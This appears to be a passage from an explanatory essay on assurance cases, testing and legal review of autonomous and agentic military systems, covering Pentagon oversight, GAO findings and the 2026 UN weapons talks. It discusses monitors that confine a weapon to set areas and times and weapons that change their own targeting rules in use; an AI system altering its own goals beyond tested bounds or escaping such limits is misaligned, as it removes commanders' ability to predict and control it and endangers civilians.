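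### Why narrow claims hold up better

If the army had claimed instead that the drone is safe in combat, it would need evidence about snow, cities, jamming, decoys and every later version of the software, and one bad result in any of these would refute the claim. A failure in snow does not refute the narrow claim, because the envelope excludes snow.

Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agentic systems in general. They found that the published methods cannot support a broad claim about how such a system will behave, but could support narrower claims as they mature. For example, a tester might claim that a system stays within a bounded mission, that its whole sequence of actions meets stated criteria, that software enforces certain limits, or that its results vary by a known amount between runs. Some of the methods needed for these claims are ready to use. Others exist, but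 nobody has validated them for agentic systems, and for some problems Richard and colleagues found no candidate method.

A broad claim that depends on many narrow ones can be much less certain than any of them. Richard and colleagues derive ten claims that an assurance case for an agentic system might need. If testers established each with 95% confidence, their confidence that all ten are true could be as low as 50%. It would be about 60% if errors in the claims were independent.

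Narrowing a claim also has drawbacks. If snow falls in November and the tests did not cover snow, the commander must either leave the drones unused or fly them without evidence that they work in those conditions, and a force that badly needs reconnaissance will probably fly them. A developer can also limit the claim to whatever the system happens to do well, until the claim is true but of little use. Commanders should therefore write down the conditions they expect to fight in before they see the test results.

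An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, the equivalent document for hazards. A review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An army can reduce this risk by paying an independent team to look for flaws in the argument, and by recording in the case what evidence would make it withdraw the system.

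### Who decides in the United States and Britain

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires two senior reviews of most new autonomous weapons. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. Before troops receive the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

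At the later review, these officials check that the weapon has performed as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They also check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews but not the separate legal review.

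Two approvals are suitable for a weapon that does not change after officials review it. Richard and colleagues want the decision to field an agentic system to become "a continuing act", because some of the evidence about it can come only from service. The directive's rules on monitoring and repeat reviews help only if somebody notices that the weapon has changed. The update ordered in the June 2026 memorandum was due by 3 September and could change the review for either approval.

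In its 2022 air doctrine, which Lundgren and Wood quote, Britain declares that it "does not possess armed autonomous aircraft systems" and has no intention of developing them. The declaration does not cover weapons on land or at sea, and its scope depends on what the Ministry of Defence counts as autonomous. A treaty also obliges Britain to review the legality of every new weapon, and armed services lawyers do this at the Ministry's doctrine centre.

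### Speed and scrutiny at the Pentagon

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that gave priority to speed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, described the strategy in its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. According to the report, Hegseth set new timelines, called for the Department to become an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, and told it to use AI models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses.

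In 2025, Hegseth had already ordered a large cut to the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports on whether testing was adequate. The armed services have their own test organisations, so trials can continue. But the Director's office gives a judgement from outside the service that wants the weapon, and with fewer people it can examine fewer programmes closely.

When the Department launched Agent Network in June 2026, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. A programme can carry out all of these activities without showing that the system is fit for use. To judge the results, an outsider would need to know what the Department claims about Agent Network, under which conditions those claims apply, and what result would stop its use.

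The GAO examined how the Department applies its guidance on responsible AI, which includes six tenets from a 2021 memorandum. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of ten officials, each involved in a different AI project. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which suggests those teams were looking for them. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets.

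Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. This is the most worrying answer for testers, because expiry dates and drift checks are useless unless someone carries them out. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole Department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Even if the GAO had picked the ten at random, the true share of projects with this problem could be from about 7% to 65%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, and their teams may not have planned the monitoring yet.

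The GAO also found that the Pentagon division that supports responsible AI was understaffed. The division had permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought the Department was unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the Department address the shortage and define officials' roles in the forum where they discuss these issues. The Department agreed but, according to NPR, had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

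### Field early, field in stages, or prohibit

In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth argued for early fielding, saying that in the race for military AI, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Supporters of this view can add that the enemy's real tactics never appear on a test range, so forces learn fastest from use. Twenty drones each flying five times a day would complete 3,000 flights in a month, which would take most test teams years.

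If the drone fails on one flight in 100, that month would also produce about 30 failures. An army at war might accept losing 30 reconnaissance drones in exchange for what it learned, but it could hardly accept 30 strikes on the wrong people. The case for early fielding is therefore much stronger for cheap unarmed systems, and it depends on somebody recording the failures and acting on them. Hegseth's comparison also needs an estimate of both risks, and without testing nobody can estimate the harm an imperfect system would do.

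Staged fielding is a compromise in which the army first uses a few drones in the conditions it has tested, and allows harder missions only as evidence accumulates. For example, the army might require 299 flights without a serious failure before each step to harder missions, which would show with 95% confidence that such failures happen on fewer than 1% of flights of that kind. Richard and colleagues recommend staged fielding together with monitoring in service, and want "defined expiry conditions and assigned ownership" for the uncertainty that remains.

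The weakness of this plan is that success at one stage mainly shows how the drone behaves in that stage's conditions. Trouble-free flights over farmland do not predict how it will behave over a city, so the first city flights remain risky and the army needs separate tests before attempting them. A commander under attack may also skip stages. But the plan limits how many people an unknown fault can harm, and it produces the records that early fielding is supposed to produce but may not.

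Those who favour prohibition mostly want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, says a new treaty "must prohibit unpredictable AWS", meaning autonomous weapon systems whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and limit what the rest may target and where and for how long they may operate. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, wrote before the November conference that "nothing less than a move to negotiating a legally binding instrument is acceptable".

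The ban on targeting people has more to do with the difficulty of judging intent than with whether a weapon changes after its tests. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A civilian who steals them for personal gain keeps legal protection from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts. The two may look identical to a sensor. A soldier who lays down a rifle to surrender may also look much like one who is about to fire. Even if the weapon never changed, repeated tests would not show testers how to tell these cases apart, because the difference lies in what the person intends.

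### The legal argument against self-changing weapons

A different argument for prohibition concerns weapons that change their own rules or goals in use. It combines the ICRC's account of the law with the claim by Lundgren and Wood that such weapons almost certainly cannot undergo the necessary tests:

1. A state must determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful.
2. To determine this, it has to predict what the weapon will do.
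3. To predict this, it needs test results that stay valid while the weapon is in use.
4. A weapon that changes its own rules or goals in use makes its test results invalid.

If all four premises are true, no state can complete the legal review of such a weapon, so no state that is required to conduct the review may field the weapon.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Turkey are not. The Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own rules, which it can change. Article 36 lets each state design its own procedure and does not require it to publish the result, so outsiders can rarely tell how carefully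 a state has reviewed a weapon.

The ICRC's argument does not depend on the protocol, because it rests on customary law, which binds every state. Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, including any that users cannot direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC argues that people cannot direct a weapon if they cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, and that using it is "tantamount to blind firing". If this is right, states outside the protocol are also prohibited from using unpredictable weapons, though they may still disagree about which weapons are unpredictable.

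A state reviewing a weapon considers its normal or expected use and does not have to predict every possible outcome. Gunners do not know where the next shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter, and the law lets them fire on that basis. The ICRC applies a stricter standard to complex swarms, arguing that a commander could hardly anticipate their effects because people can describe their behaviour only by probabilities. This argument would apply equally to artillery, which the law permits. The objection is much stronger when nobody knows the probabilities, or when they change after the trials, as they could for a weapon that learns.

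The ICRC also wants reviewers to be able to explain the weapon's output, though this seems less essential than being able to predict it. If a missile's seeker picked the right ship in 9,990 of 10,000 varied trials, a reviewer would have good grounds to expect similar results in similar conditions, even if nobody could explain how the seeker did it. An explanation becomes important when conditions change, because it may be the only way to judge whether the old results still apply.

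Bounded use offers one alternative to testing as a basis for prediction. If a monitor enforces limits on area and time, a commander can predict the area and period in which any strike will happen, even if the weapon's own software has changed. The commander then needs to know that every strike the monitor permits would be lawful. The ICRC relies on the same reasoning. It says users must judge all possible strikes when they activate the weapon, and can do this only under strict limits on targets, area and duration.

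Time limits matter because the surroundings change too. Suppose a civilian ship crosses the marked area once every 50 hours on average, at random times. The chance of at least one crossing is about 4% in two hours and 38% in a day. The type of target matters for a similar reason. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use, so a weapon activated in the morning might strike it lawfully at noon but unlawfully at two. A warship or missile is far less likely to change status.

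Armed forces already accept such limits. According to the ICRC, they generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles and radars, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator supervising who can intervene. Landmines, which the ICRC counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons, are the exception, and their history shows how limits on use can fail. States agreed restrictions on landmines in 1980 and tightened them in 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine stays active. Most states then decided these rules were not enough and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, which go off when a person approaches or touches them.

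Learning does not always invalidate a weapon's tests. If a weapon finished learning before its trials, it does not change its own rules in use, so the test results still apply. Learning between missions is also compatible with testing, provided that testers and lawyers examine each new version. The ICRC accepts that a state can review a weapon again after a change, and it requires a new review when learning alters how the weapon selects or attacks targets. This requirement does not cover learning that only improves fuel use, for example.

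For a weapon that adjusts its targeting during every flight, this rule is close to a ban. A hundred such weapons that each flew twice a day could need 200 legal reviews a day. Approving a range of changes in advance would reduce the number of reviews, but the state would have to show that every version within the range is lawful. That is realistic only for simple settings such as a recognition threshold.

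The argument therefore applies to fewer weapons than it first appears to. It is strong against a weapon that can change how it chooses targets during use, beyond any range that testers have checked, if no outside mechanism confines the weapon to places and times where every possible strike would be lawful. It gives no reason to ban weapons that do not learn during use, or learning that cannot affect the use of force.

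The legal argument for demanding more of a machine than of a soldier is that Article 36 applies to weapons, while the laws of war place duties on people. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order and stand trial for a crime. The ICRC holds that human commanders and combatants must fulfil these duties, whatever technical tasks they give to a machine. This argument responds to the concern that the demand is inconsistent, since soldiers also learn in combat, revise their goals and sometimes disobey, and armies send them into battle without having tested them in every situation or being able to predict their conduct.

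Examiners can infer less about a machine than about a soldier from the same training course, just as they can infer less about a self-driving car than about a human driver from the same driving test.

Neither reply would satisfy someone who believes that a learning weapon would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. If that were true, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. But a state would need evidence for it, which is hard to get with present test methods because the weapon keeps changing.

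### The UN talks of 2026

States have discussed these questions in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Its expert group began drafting elements of a possible agreement in 2024. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the group's December draft, would require states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The word "significantly" leaves open how many small adjustments add up to a large one.

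By July 2026, according to ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the group's draft report prohibited the use of these weapons where users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also called for testing in realistic and variable conditions, and for adequate predictability and reliability in how the weapons identify, select and engage targets. The draft set no numerical threshold for adequacy, so two states could disagree about whether the same test results were good enough.

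The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but regretted that it did not ban weapons that target people. It also objected that the group had removed an earlier provision limiting targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. That limit would have excluded the bus. In a UN transcript, Turkey's delegation states that the references to human control and judgement create no new legal standards and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding agreement.

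The group adopted its final report by consensus in September, leaving the November review conference to decide what to do with it. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two proposals from October. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

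The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the consensus rule let a few opponents block the mandate. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

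Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both reactions are fair, since the group may now draft rules but has no guarantee that they will be binding.

Russia's argument that existing law is enough has some support in the ICRC's legal reasoning. The ICRC believes that a rigorous review under existing law should already stop unacceptable weapons and lead to many of the limits it wants. But it also points out that states disagree about what existing law requires, and a treaty could settle some of those disagreements, such as whether a weapon may alter its targeting between strikes.

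Supporters of a treaty have another option under the same convention. According to Stop Killer Robots, a majority of the parties, 65 or more, can call a negotiating conference open to all states. The United States and Russia could not block the conference by themselves, but they would not have to sign any resulting treaty.
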